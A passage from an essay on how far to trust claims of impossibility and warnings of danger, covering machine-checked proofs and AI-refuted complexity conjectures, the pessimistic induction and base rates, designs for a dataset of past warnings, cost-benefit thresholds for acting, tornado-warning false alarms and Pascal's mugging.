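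Computers have since made checking practical. In a language called Lean, mathematicians or AI systems write out a proof in enough detail for a small program to verify every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom completed such a check of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The classification is a huge impossibility claim, since it rules out any building block not on the list. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the mistakes found were minor, such as misprints and omitted conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

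The classification survived all 34. The most substantial problem affected a published argument for a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues got around it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Lidovky.cz's *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu* reports that in 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir found that a 1965 proof, on which part of modern geometry depends, was invalid. Its author had forgotten to copy a symbol, but a slightly newer proof of the same result was sound. So proofs contain errors more often than the claims they support are false. Mathematicians usually have several reasons to believe a theorem, and some of these still hold when one argument fails.

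Checking also confirms many claims of impossibility. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that certain equations have no whole-number solutions. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* quotes Buzzard as saying that the proof assumes nothing beyond "the axioms of mathematics".

New proofs have more errors than ones that experts have used for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 repaired. Withdrawals came to less than 1 percent of the problems, although that figure could only rise as people read more of the papers.

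A computer check doesn't completely settle a claim either. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written its checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The larger risk is that somebody translates the claim into Lean incorrectly. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, and the agents have produced valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. This is a milder form of von Neumann's problem, since the proof is correct but proves something other than what people wanted to know.

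### Conjectured limits

Some limits fall between judgements and proofs because specialists believe in them and use them but haven't proved them. Computer scientists have many of these, and several were proved or disproved in the autumn of 2026.

The most important impossibility claim to fail was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions, each of which names three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in the position stated for it. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found better methods, the best taking about 1.31ⁿ steps, or roughly 2 to the power 0.39n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit, so that for some constant c greater than zero, every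 method needs at least 2 to the power cn steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by its AI, that disproves this. Lance Fortnow explains it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is at most:

2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for some fixed multiple. The ratio of this exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. The same result disproves a stronger version of the hypothesis.

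The shrinking is extremely slow. If we take the fixed multiple to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for 1,000 switches is about 1.05n, which is worse than trying every setting. It doesn't fall below the old figure of 0.39n until there are about 2 to the power 550 switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. On that assumption, someone who said "nobody will solve large 3-SAT puzzles quickly with this method" would still be right, although the hypothesis is false.

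Researchers valued the hypothesis because so many other limits followed from it. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* gives Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 published papers had assumed it. These are three of the limits that have lost their support:

| Task | Limit that followed from the hypothesis or its stronger version |
|---|---|
| Find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another | The time must grow exponentially with the number of people |
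| Find such a group of a given size k | No method is much better than trying every group of k people |
| Given n long rows of zeros and ones, find two that never have a one in the same place | No method is appreciably faster than comparing every pair |

The theorems in these papers are still valid. They have the form "if the hypothesis is true, this task is hard", but they are no longer evidence that the task is hard. Fortnow points out that the limits themselves may still be true. The new method also yields no new results for some other famous problems, such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities.

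The grounds for believing the Exponential Time Hypothesis were always much weaker than a proof. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch had drafted a note on why he believed several such limits, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reasons for believing the hypothesis were that many people had looked for a faster method without success, and that it seemed true to him. Ryan Williams, a prominent researcher in the field, had long doubted it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

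Gasarch's draft covered four conjectured limits, and three have now failed: the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero), and a conjecture about APSP (finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network). The fourth, that P is not equal to NP, is still open. It means roughly that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Gasarch had an extra reason for believing this one. A fast method for 3-SAT would yield a fast method for every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which he found too good to be true. He regretted having no comparable argument for the other three.

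Gasarch wrote this before he knew what would happen, which makes it a fairer sample than a list of famous mistakes, but it covers only four cases. Other conjectured limits held up better that autumn. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI proved it, with a Lean certificate. In 1979, Leslie Valiant made a conjecture about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is ad − bc, and mathematicians know efficient shortcuts for calculating determinants. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and Anthropic and OpenAI both proved this on the same day in November, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

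| Conjectured limit | Outcome in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | False |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | False: n to the power 1.9992 is enough |
| APSP takes about n³ steps | False: n to the power 2.9995 is enough |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proved |
| The permanent has no efficient shortcut | Proved |

Even if these five cases were a random sample, three failures would give a range of 23 to 88 percent for the failure rate, by the formula used for Mazur's alarms. But they aren't a random sample. Refuting a conjectured limit takes only one fast method, while proving it requires ruling out every possible method. If that makes refutations easier to find, false conjectures will be overrepresented among those settled so far.

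Two of the three failures were also very narrow. With a million numbers, the new method for 3SUM would save about 1 percent of the steps, if each step took as long as before. Gasarch suggests that researchers could replace the old conjecture with one that nobody can do better than n to the power 1.5. The old conjecture was still a good answer for anyone who wanted to know whether 3SUM would become easy in practice, but not for anyone who needed it to be exactly true to prove other theorems.

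Specialists can also wrongly call something possible, which by Clarke's law should almost never happen. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n to the power ω steps, and since the 1960s researchers have gradually lowered the best known value of ω. Many hoped it would reach 2. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that it would, although he saw no strong argument either way. OpenAI lowered the value to 9/4 in October and proved in November that it can't go any lower.

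### Testing a new claim

These records suggest three questions about any new claim of impossibility. Is it a judgement, a proof or a conjecture? What assumptions does it depend on? Could anyone or anything make those assumptions false? Suppose officials respond to a warning about a cracked dam by saying that the dam can't burst. They could have at least three grounds for saying so.

| Grounds for the claim | What the claim assumes | What could make the assumption false |
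|---|---|---|
| Judgement: an expert has seen many similar dams, and none has burst | This dam and its future resemble the others | A larger flood than any of those dams has faced |
| Proof: a calculation shows that the wall will hold 40 metres of water | The concrete is as strong as the plans specify, and the water stays below 40 metres | Poor concrete or a blocked outlet |
| Conjecture: nobody has found a way for the dam to burst | People have searched well enough to find one | A more thorough search |

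The calculation is the strongest of the three, but it doesn't show whether the concrete is cracked. If an engineer says it is, the officials would have to inspect it. It also matters whether anyone is trying to change the conditions. Nobody has a reason to weaken the dam, but by 1940 several governments had a reason to make a chain reaction work.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) show how to estimate the remaining risk. They multiply the chance of a disaster if the argument is sound by the chance that it is sound, then add the chance of a disaster if the argument fails multiplied by the chance that it fails. Suppose a calculation rules out a burst, but there is a 5 percent chance that one of its assumptions is wrong, and a 10 percent chance of a burst if so. The risk is then 0.5 percent, all of it from the assumptions. Drilling a sample from the wall might reduce that risk,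 but rechecking the arithmetic would not.

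## What evidence would make the two arguments usable?

Philosophers of science have argued for more than forty years about an inference much like the one from coffee. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked the view that a scientific theory's success is a sign that it is at least roughly true. He listed a dozen theories that had once succeeded but relied on things scientists no longer believe in, such as phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. He said that for every highly successful past theory whose central objects still seem real, one could find half a dozen whose central objects do not. Other writers inferred that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic induction.

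The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes an older dispute that contains counterparts to both of the arguments Alexander criticized. In Paris in the 1890s, public intellectuals declared science bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing. The physiologist Charles Richet replied in 1895 with an example of an impossibility claim that had failed. In 1823 two chemists had written that it was almost certain nobody would ever find the colouring matter of blood, and forty years later others had isolated it. Richet concluded that it is unreasonable to say we will never answer a given scientific question. Both sides argued from selected failures, and neither counted how often theories or impossibility claims had failed.

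### The base-rate objection

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected that even if Laudan described his cases correctly, they do not show that success is poor evidence of truth. Suppose that every true theory succeeds but only one false theory in twenty does, so that success is strong evidence of truth. If only one of 121 past theories was true, six of the 120 false ones would also have succeeded, which gives Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to one successful true one. If half of today's theories are true, the same success rates would give twenty successful true theories for every successful false one. The historical ratio might therefore mean only that true theories used to be rare.

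Magnus and Callender's *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004) found the same mistake in the opposing argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were false. They compared it to misreading a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If one person in a group of 1,000 has the disease, about 51 people in the group will test positive, and only one of them will be ill.

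The same objection applies to warnings. If most panic-like warnings in the nineteenth century were false, that may be because warnings that resemble a panic are more likely to be false. But most warnings of every kind may have been false then, perhaps because few people could test their fears. In that case, we can infer little from the record about a panic-like warning today. To tell these explanations apart, we would also need to know how often sober warnings from the same years were false.

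Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, doubted that anyone could collect the equivalent for theories. Lewis had suggested taking a random sample of false theories and finding out how many had succeeded. Saatsi asked whether the population of failures should consist of the proposals of eminent scientists, everything in the journals, or something else. He also argued that Laudan did not need a rate, because Laudan only wanted to break the supposed link between success and truth. That may well save Laudan's argument, but it doesn't help someone who says a new warning is probably false, which is a claim about a rate.

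Magnus and Callender thought such disputes make no progress because they rest on what they called wholesale arguments, which draw one conclusion about all or most of the theories in mature science. A retail argument concerns one kind of thing, such as atoms. Physicists came to accept atoms because of the theory of Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a liquid) and Jean Perrin's experiments on it. They did not argue that atoms must exist because most atomic theories turn out to be true. Wholesale arguments depend on the base rate of true theories. Magnus and Callender saw no way to find that rate, and added that anyone who knew it would no longer need the argument.

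The coffee argument is a wholesale argument, and inspecting the dam would produce a retail one. But warnings are easier to study than theories. As Magnus and Callender point out, people with a disease eventually develop symptoms, whereas nothing comparable later reveals that a theory is true. Warnings are more like the disease, since the lead from petrol did eventually show up in children's blood. Retail arguments can also use base rates. Physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other events would look like it, and they could work that out from separate, well-tested theories. The European records of drug safety signals provide a rate of this limited kind for new suspicions about medicines.

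### Drawing theories at random

To answer Laudan's hand-picked list, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew theories at random. In 2013 he searched three scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the word "theory", got 124 results and picked 40 with a random number generator. He judged that scientists still accepted 29 of the 40, had abandoned 6 and were debating 5. The philosopher K. Brad Wray called this preliminary, so Mizrahi drew a second sample in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. This time he also searched for "entity" and "posit", and got 1,046 entries. Of the 40 he drew, 32 were accepted, 3 abandoned and 5 debated.

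If we treat the entries as a fair sample, the formula used for Mazur's alarms gives an abandonment rate of 7 to 29 percent for the first study and 3 to 20 percent for the second. Both ranges are far below Laudan's six in seven. The difficulty is the population the entries were drawn from.

Greg Frost-Arnold, in *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), liked the idea of collecting data but pointed out that three of the four books describe current science, so discarded theories are much less likely to be in them. Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries of chemistry and physics have entries on discarded ideas. Those entries show that the books include some discarded theories, but not that such theories are as likely to be included as current ones.

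Frost-Arnold's other main worry was that recent theories have had less time to fail, which matters a great deal because science has grown so fast. Mizrahi cites Ludwig Fahrbach's estimate that scientists did half of all scientific work in the last 15 to 20 years. He also relies on Fahrbach to argue that Laudan's list is unrepresentative, because scientists abandoned every theory on it more than 100 years ago, during the first 5 percent of all scientific work. But the same growth undermines Mizrahi's samples. Suppose that the number of theories ever proposed doubles every 20 years, and that scientists abandon every theory exactly 60 years after it is proposed. Theories more than 60 years old would always make up only one-eighth of the total, so a random sample would contain about 12 percent abandoned theories, much as Mizrahi's did, even though every theory eventually fails.

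Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. Mizrahi listed jumping genes as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He listed epigenesis, the idea that an embryo's organs form gradually, as abandoned, although it replaced the rival view that the organs exist in miniature from the start. Several of the accepted entries, such as "cell" and "oxidation", are hardly theories. These errors are small, and correcting the first two would help his case, but a second coder would probably have caught them.

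Drawing a random sample is easy, but the sample is of little use until researchers have defined the population and accounted for the ages of the cases in it. An encyclopedia of famous scares would be a poor source for a sample of warnings, just as a modern chemistry dictionary would be a poor source for a sample of abandoned theories.

### A dataset of warnings

The collections that people cite today are not representative samples of past warnings. Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper clippings about fears of new technology, and describes looking back at them as "the best antidote to fear of the new". The investor Marc Andreessen has written that its history makes the pattern of panics "vividly clear". Clippings chosen to counter fear of new technology cannot show how common false alarms were. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls the base rate of failed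 predictions of mental decline "informative", and says this rate should lower our expectation that the latest prediction will come true. Its evidence is a handful of technologies, including writing, printing and the calculator.

To build a usable dataset, researchers would have to decide how to sample warnings before looking at any outcomes. They might collect every warning in 300 issues of four newspapers and four scientific journals, drawn at random from 1950 to 1990. Stopping at 1990 gives each danger at least 35 years to appear. The researchers would also have to define a warning in advance, for example as a statement by a named person or body that a specified thing will or may seriously harm many people. They should report results for newspapers and journals separately. The results would apply only to published warnings.

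Researchers should also count each distinct claim once and record repetitions separately, because one campaigner who repeats a false warning every month could account for most of the false alarms in a newspaper. Saatsi describes a similar problem, using an example by Marc Lange in which a company's ten-member board has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. A new member might expect most of the board to be gone soon, but nine of the ten may have served the whole time while only one seat changed.

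| What to record about each warning | What it would allow researchers to test |
|---|---|
| Who gave it, and what they stood to gain | Whether warnings from interested parties are less often true |
| The evidence they offered at the time | Whether experiments are a better sign than anecdotes |
| Whether people building the technology agreed | Whether a warning from insiders is more often true |
| The size and date of the claimed harm | Whether the harm came, and how much of it |
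| What anyone did in response | Whether the response could have prevented the harm |

People worried about AI have asked for a dataset with some of these columns because sceptics so often tell them that panics about technology are always wrong. One proposal was to spend up to $20,000 hiring researchers to list past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. For each claim, they would note whether several people working on the technology had thought it dangerous, and whether the claim could have survived scrutiny at the time. These are good questions, but the proposal did not include a rule for finding the cases. Without one, a researcher who hopes to answer the sceptics could easily remember more warnings about nuclear weapons than about bicycles.

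Early in this century, some people feared that tiny self-copying machines would escape and consume everything ("grey goo"). Some enthusiasts who took molecular machines seriously wanted to build them, and around 2005 one group expected the technology within ten years. Nobody has built it, so the forecast of the date was wrong, but the claim that such machines would be dangerous is untested. A dataset needs separate entries for "this will exist soon" and "this will do harm if it exists", or the enthusiasts will get credit or blame for the wrong claim.

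Nobody seems to have built the full dataset since, though parts of it exist. A collection of technology predictions that appeared in May 2026 records who made each prediction, when they made it and the year they named, and sorts the outcomes into five categories. Most entries still lack a link to the original source, and the collection covers promises more than warnings. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025) reports on repeated surveys of Dutch public opinion about ChatGPT and a computer analysis of the news coverage. The researchers gathered their data before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight could not affect what they recorded. But they measured attention and concern, not whether particular warnings were right.

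### Judging the cases

One group of coders should read each warning as it first appeared and judge how good its evidence was, without knowing what happened later. Famous names would reveal the outcome, so someone else would have to disguise them first, for example by replacing "asbestos" with "a mineral fibre used in buildings". Some coders will still recognise cases and should say so, so that the researchers can check whether the results change when they leave those cases out. A second group should judge the outcomes without seeing the first group's scores.

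Coders should score outcomes on a scale, so that a serious harm doesn't count as zero because it was smaller than predicted. If a scientist warned of 10,000 deaths and 2,000 people died, the warning would score 20 percent. Readers could then decide whether that is enough to call the warning true. Coders would have to use rough bands for the many warnings that give no number. "Averted" should be a separate category, only for cases with some evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as the outcome in a country that took no precautions. Cases that nobody can settle should go under "undecided".

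The researchers should also publish every disagreement between coders, because the rate of agreement alone can be misleading. Suppose two coders each call 70 percent of warnings false and agree on 80 cases out of 100. If they had assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 58 cases (49 false and 9 true). Their agreement is therefore only about half of the possible improvement over chance (22 of 42 cases). A list of the 20 disputed cases would show readers whether the coders disagree about facts or about what counts as harm.

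### How many warnings would be enough?

The number of cases depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. Suppose 60 percent of warnings from scientific institutions are true, but only 30 percent of those from campaign groups. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and p̄ their average. The number of warnings needed in each group is about:

(1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

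This comes to 42 alarms in each group, but Mazur had only 31 altogether. Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 percent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it does exist.

| Situation | Warnings needed |
|---|---|
| Rates of 60 and 30 percent | 42 in each group |
| The same, but coders get one verdict in ten wrong | 67 in each group |
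| The same, but a third of the cases stay undecided | 63 in each group |
| Rates of 40 and 30 percent | 356 in each group |

Wrong verdicts make the two rates look closer than they are. If coders misjudge a tenth of the true warnings and a tenth of the false ones, rates of 60 and 30 percent will look like 58 and 34.

Some features will also be uncommon. If only one warning in ten has the support of people building the technology, researchers would need about 220 warnings to get 22 of that kind to compare with the rest, again assuming rates of 60 and 30 percent. That is a modest sample for social science, but a budget of $20,000 would allow only about $90 per warning. That might pay for finding and coding each one, but not for the kind of investigation Quiggin gave to Y2K.

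### A dataset of impossibility claims

Claims of impossibility would need their own dataset, with judgements, proofs and conjectured limits in separate lists. Researchers could search old surveys, and journals from set years, for expert judgements, using phrases such as "will never be able to". They could draw proofs at random from an index of published theorems. Each entry should give the exact wording, the assumptions and any time limit. The Prevost and Dumas remark about blood, which Richet quoted, would count as a judgement. They based it on their own failed attempts, and somebody disproved it about 40 years later.

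Researchers need to judge both whether a proof's theorem is correct and whether it means what people took it to mean. Von Neumann's result on hidden variables would count as a correct theorem that people misinterpreted. Showing that proofs rarely fail takes a fairly large sample. If researchers find no failures in n proofs, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so they would need about 300 proofs, all sound, to show that fewer than 1 percent are wrong.

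Judgements that something will never happen are harder to score, because they can fail at any time. Actuaries have the same difficulty with people who are still alive, and their method would work here. Suppose researchers have 100 claims made 60 years ago and 100 made 30 years ago. In each group, 20 claims fail within their first 30 years, and 20 of the 80 survivors in the older group fail in the next 30. A simple count gives 60 failures in 200, or 30 percent. But the chance of lasting the first 30 years is 80 percent and the chance of then lasting the next 30 is 75 percent, so 60 percent of claims last 60 years and 40 percent fail. This method would have helped Mizrahi too, since it does not treat a young theory as one that has already survived.

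The dataset should also show how hard people tried to do what was said to be impossible. A claim that has stood for 50 years while thousands of people tried to refute it has passed a much harder test than one that everybody ignored.

### Dangers without a precedent

Even a perfect record of past warnings would not give us a rate for a danger unlike any in it. Magnus and Callender explain why with an example in which someone pours half the balls from one urn into a second, and we draw at random only from the second. Even fair draws describe the first urn only if both urns contain the same mixture. Past warnings are like the second urn, and sampling them cannot show that new warnings have the same mixture of true and false alarms.

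For most new warnings this is a small worry. A suspicion about a new painkiller, for example, arises in much the same way as earlier ones, through the same doctors and reporting systems. The worry becomes large when the new danger works in a way that no earlier one did, or when the people giving the warning have methods that their predecessors lacked.

Suppose the dataset shows that 30 percent of past warnings were true, and we think there is an even chance that the new warning is of the same sort. If it isn't, we have no record to consult and can only put its chance of being true between 10 and 80 percent. Averaging the two possibilities gives an overall chance between 20 and 55 percent. Expanding the dataset from 100 warnings to 10,000 would make the 30 percent figure more precise but leave that range almost as wide.

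Only a retail argument, one based on the details of the particular case, can then narrow the uncertainty. When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a list of earlier scares about explosives would not have helped them, so they had to calculate how fast hot air loses energy.

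## When is a low base rate enough to dismiss a warning?

Suppose researchers built such a dataset and found that only 5 percent of warnings like the new one had been true. A listener might use that figure to justify disbelieving the warning, not acting on it, or not even looking into it. Each of these responses becomes reasonable at a different probability, though people often treat them as one decision. Anyone who thinks a warning is less than 50 percent likely to be true can fairly call it probably false, but whether they can also ignore it depends on how much they could lose if it is true.

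A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0*, criticizes people for skipping this second question. One of its examples is whether shrimp are sentient. People who care about shrimp welfare and people who don't may differ only modestly in how likely they think sentience is, yet those who don't care act as if the chance were zero.

### The threshold for acting

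Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss if it strikes and nobody has acted, r the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and C the cost of acting. On average, acting saves p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when:

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L)

Suppose the collapse of the cracked dam would do $1 billion in damage, and lowering the water would prevent half of that but cost $5 million in lost electricity. Lowering the water is then worthwhile if the chance of collapse is above 5/500, or 1 percent. A warning that is 95 percent likely to be false still has a 5 percent chance of being true, which is well above that threshold. If the town lowered the water after 100 such warnings, it would spend $500 million, on average $475 million of it on false alarms, and prevent an average of $2.5 billion in damage.

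Now suppose a city depends on the reservoir, so lowering the water would cost 200 million. The threshold for acting rises to 40 percent. Acting on the same 100 warnings would cost 20,000 million and prevent only 2,500 million in damage, so the town should not act on a warning with a 5 percent chance of being true.

These thresholds also show when the base rate is worth arguing about. The sceptic guessed earlier that a panic-like warning has a roughly 5 to 40 percent chance of being true. Anywhere in that range, the town should take the precaution if it costs less than 25 million and refuse it if it costs more than 200 million. A better count of past warnings could change the decision only if the cost falls between those figures.

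### When a check is worth making

The town could also inspect the dam before deciding. Suppose an inspection costs 1 million, always gives the right answer, and leaves time to act. If precaution costs 200 million, finding a crack lets the town spend 200 million to save 500 million, a gain of 300 million. The inspection pays for itself if the chance of a crack is more than 1 in 300.

| Response to the warning | Reasonable if lowering the water costs 5 million | Reasonable if it costs 200 million |
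|---|---|---|
| Calling it probably false | Below 50% | Below 50% |
| Declining to act, if no inspection is possible | Below 1% | Below 40% |
| Declining to inspect | Below about 0.2% | Below about 0.3% |

When lowering the water is expensive, a 5 percent chance that the warning is true is too low to justify doing it, but about 15 times what is needed to justify an inspection. Even when lowering the water is cheap, and the town should do it if it has to decide at once, inspecting first would avoid most of the needless precautions.

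Even a cheap check is worthless if no result could change the decision. Suppose the inspectors find 80 percent of real cracks but also report cracks in 10 percent of sound dams. If the chance of a crack was 5 percent beforehand, a report of one would raise it only to about 30 percent. This is below the 40 percent threshold, so the town would leave the water level unchanged whatever the inspectors reported. If they wrongly reported cracks in only 2 percent of sound dams, a report of a crack would raise the chance to 68 percent, and the inspection would be worth up to about 8 million.

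### Rules that are nearly always right

Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes the temptation to skip the check. A security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night. They have always been the wind, so he stops getting up to look. He is right 99.9 percent of the time to assume there are no robbers, but he no longer adds anything, because a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often.

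Whether the guard is wrong to stay in his chair depends on how much the stock is worth. Suppose one noise in 1,000 is a robber, checking takes a dollar's worth of time, and checking prevents half of the loss. The guard should then check every noise if a robbery would cost more than $2,000. He clearly should in a jeweller's shop, but he might reasonably stay seated in a pillow shop, even though "It's the wind" is equally accurate in both.

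Alexander also worried about people choosing experts by their records. In another of his stories, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise an alarm, while others always say that nothing will happen. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident advisers, until nobody is left studying the volcano. This could go on for a long time, because there is a 61 percent chance of 500 years without an eruption.

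Experts like these can also make a listener overconfident. Someone who starts out 99.9 percent sure there is no danger may consult several of them and become 99.999 percent sure, even though they all applied the rule the listener already knew. Similarly, five commentators who each dismiss a warning because "panics always pass" are all making the same argument.

In his reply to Alexander, *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that such rules survive largely because they suit the people who pay for the experts. The shop probably hired the guard to deter thieves and satisfy its insurer, both of which he can do while solving a crossword. The queen's advisers likewise gave her what she rewarded. If she wanted warnings, she would work out how often to expect an alarm and become suspicious when none came. She could also test her advisers by having someone dump strange-smelling material beside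 the volcano to see who noticed.

Mowshowitz also defends the rules themselves. A guard who thought every noise had an even chance of being a robber would do better with the rock than without it, as long as he still got up when he heard breaking glass. Another of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing. Mowshowitz estimates that she would see 160,000 patients in 40 years and miss three cancers, one of them untreatable. She would also spare many other patients needless tests and treatment. At that rate, giving every patient $200 worth of tests would cost $16 million for each death prevented, even if the tests caught every cancer. That is more than American regulators usually think worth spending to save a life.

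Mowshowitz thinks some warnings do more harm than good because people feel obliged to respond to them. If a port cancels its voyages whenever somebody sees a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, the town may be better off with a forecaster who never mentions hurricanes. This is a good argument when precautions are expensive and the warnings uninformative. But a reader of *Rock is Strong* who had worked as a lifeguard gave a counterexample, estimating that somebody was drowning on only about one in 100,000 looks at the pool. Always assuming that nobody was drowning would have been far more accurate than the rule the guard used, but it would have killed children.

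### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A town that follows the threshold rule will have many false alarms. If its residents then stop responding (the cry-wolf effect), the next warning will prevent less harm, which lowers r and raises the threshold. The best place to look for this effect is the United States, where about three-quarters of tornado warnings have been false alarms.

The strongest evidence that the effect exists comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false alarm ratios, using a statistical method called regression to account for other differences, such as tornado strength. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher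 and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. These effects are large, but casualty records don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning and asked what they had done. The odds that residents had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower for each additional ten percentage points in their county's false alarm ratio.

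In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reported four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern US states. A county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said it would make them more likely to heed the next warning, and 38 percent said they would second-guess it. People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour, so these predictions are weak evidence.

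Chance does not easily explain the disagreement between the two surveys. Trainor and colleagues' published figures imply that the odds of taking protective action fall by 7 to 28 percent for every ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio. In the first half of Lim and colleagues' data, the range runs from a 3 percent fall to a 15 percent rise. The first range is probably too narrow, though, because all the respondents in a county shared one false alarm ratio and one storm, so the effective sample size is closer to the 17 counties than to the 804 respondents. In two of the counties, the recent event was a false alarm, which may have given people less reason to take cover.

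Both surveys also found that people underestimate how often warnings are wrong. In the telephone survey, 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at one or two out of ten for frequency, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50 percent. The online respondents put their local ratio at 39 percent on average, when the records showed 87 or 88 percent. So if false alarms do make people less responsive, the effect doesn't depend on people knowing the true ratio. Many may never learn it, because the National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning has proved false.

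According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes each lowered trust in the Weather Service and people's intention to respond. That makes it hard to protect trust by warning less. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which reduced false alarms but caused them to miss more tornadoes. Simmons saw merit in the change, although his earlier research with Sutter had suggested that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other.

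A moderate cry-wolf effect is likely but unproven. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, calls the effect debatable but adds that the thresholds used in real warning systems make sense only if it exists. If forecasters ignored the effect, they would have reason to warn at lower probabilities than they do now.

False alarms take up people's time even if everyone keeps heeding warnings. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion. Tornadoes killed about 60 people a year in that period. Leaving injuries aside, if everyone had sheltered throughout every warning, sheltering would have had to prevent nearly 400 deaths a year to justify the time spent, valuing a life at $7 million, a typical official figure for the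 time. The warnings then covered whole counties. Warning only the area in a storm's path lowers C for people outside it.

A single alarm also can't suit everyone, because people have different thresholds for acting. Someone with a basement can take cover easily, but a hospital can't easily move its patients. Forecasters can help by grading their warnings. They reserve a "tornado emergency" for a tornado they believe is already on the ground and likely to be catastrophic. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (2025) gives a false alarm ratio of 3 percent for these, against 69 percent for all tornado warnings. But emergencies covered only 55 percent of tornadoes in the second-highest category of strength, so a person who waited for one before taking cover would often never receive it.

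### Pascal's mugging

One objection to the threshold rule is that if a small chance of a large enough loss always justifies action, anyone can demand action by describing a large enough loss. In 2007, Yudkowsky called an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies living piously.

In the story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if you refuse. Suppose you give him one chance in a quadrillion of being able to do it, and value each life at $1 million. The rule then tells you to pay if he threatens more than five billion people. If you decide that his chance is a thousand times smaller, he can threaten a thousand times as many people, without offering any evidence.

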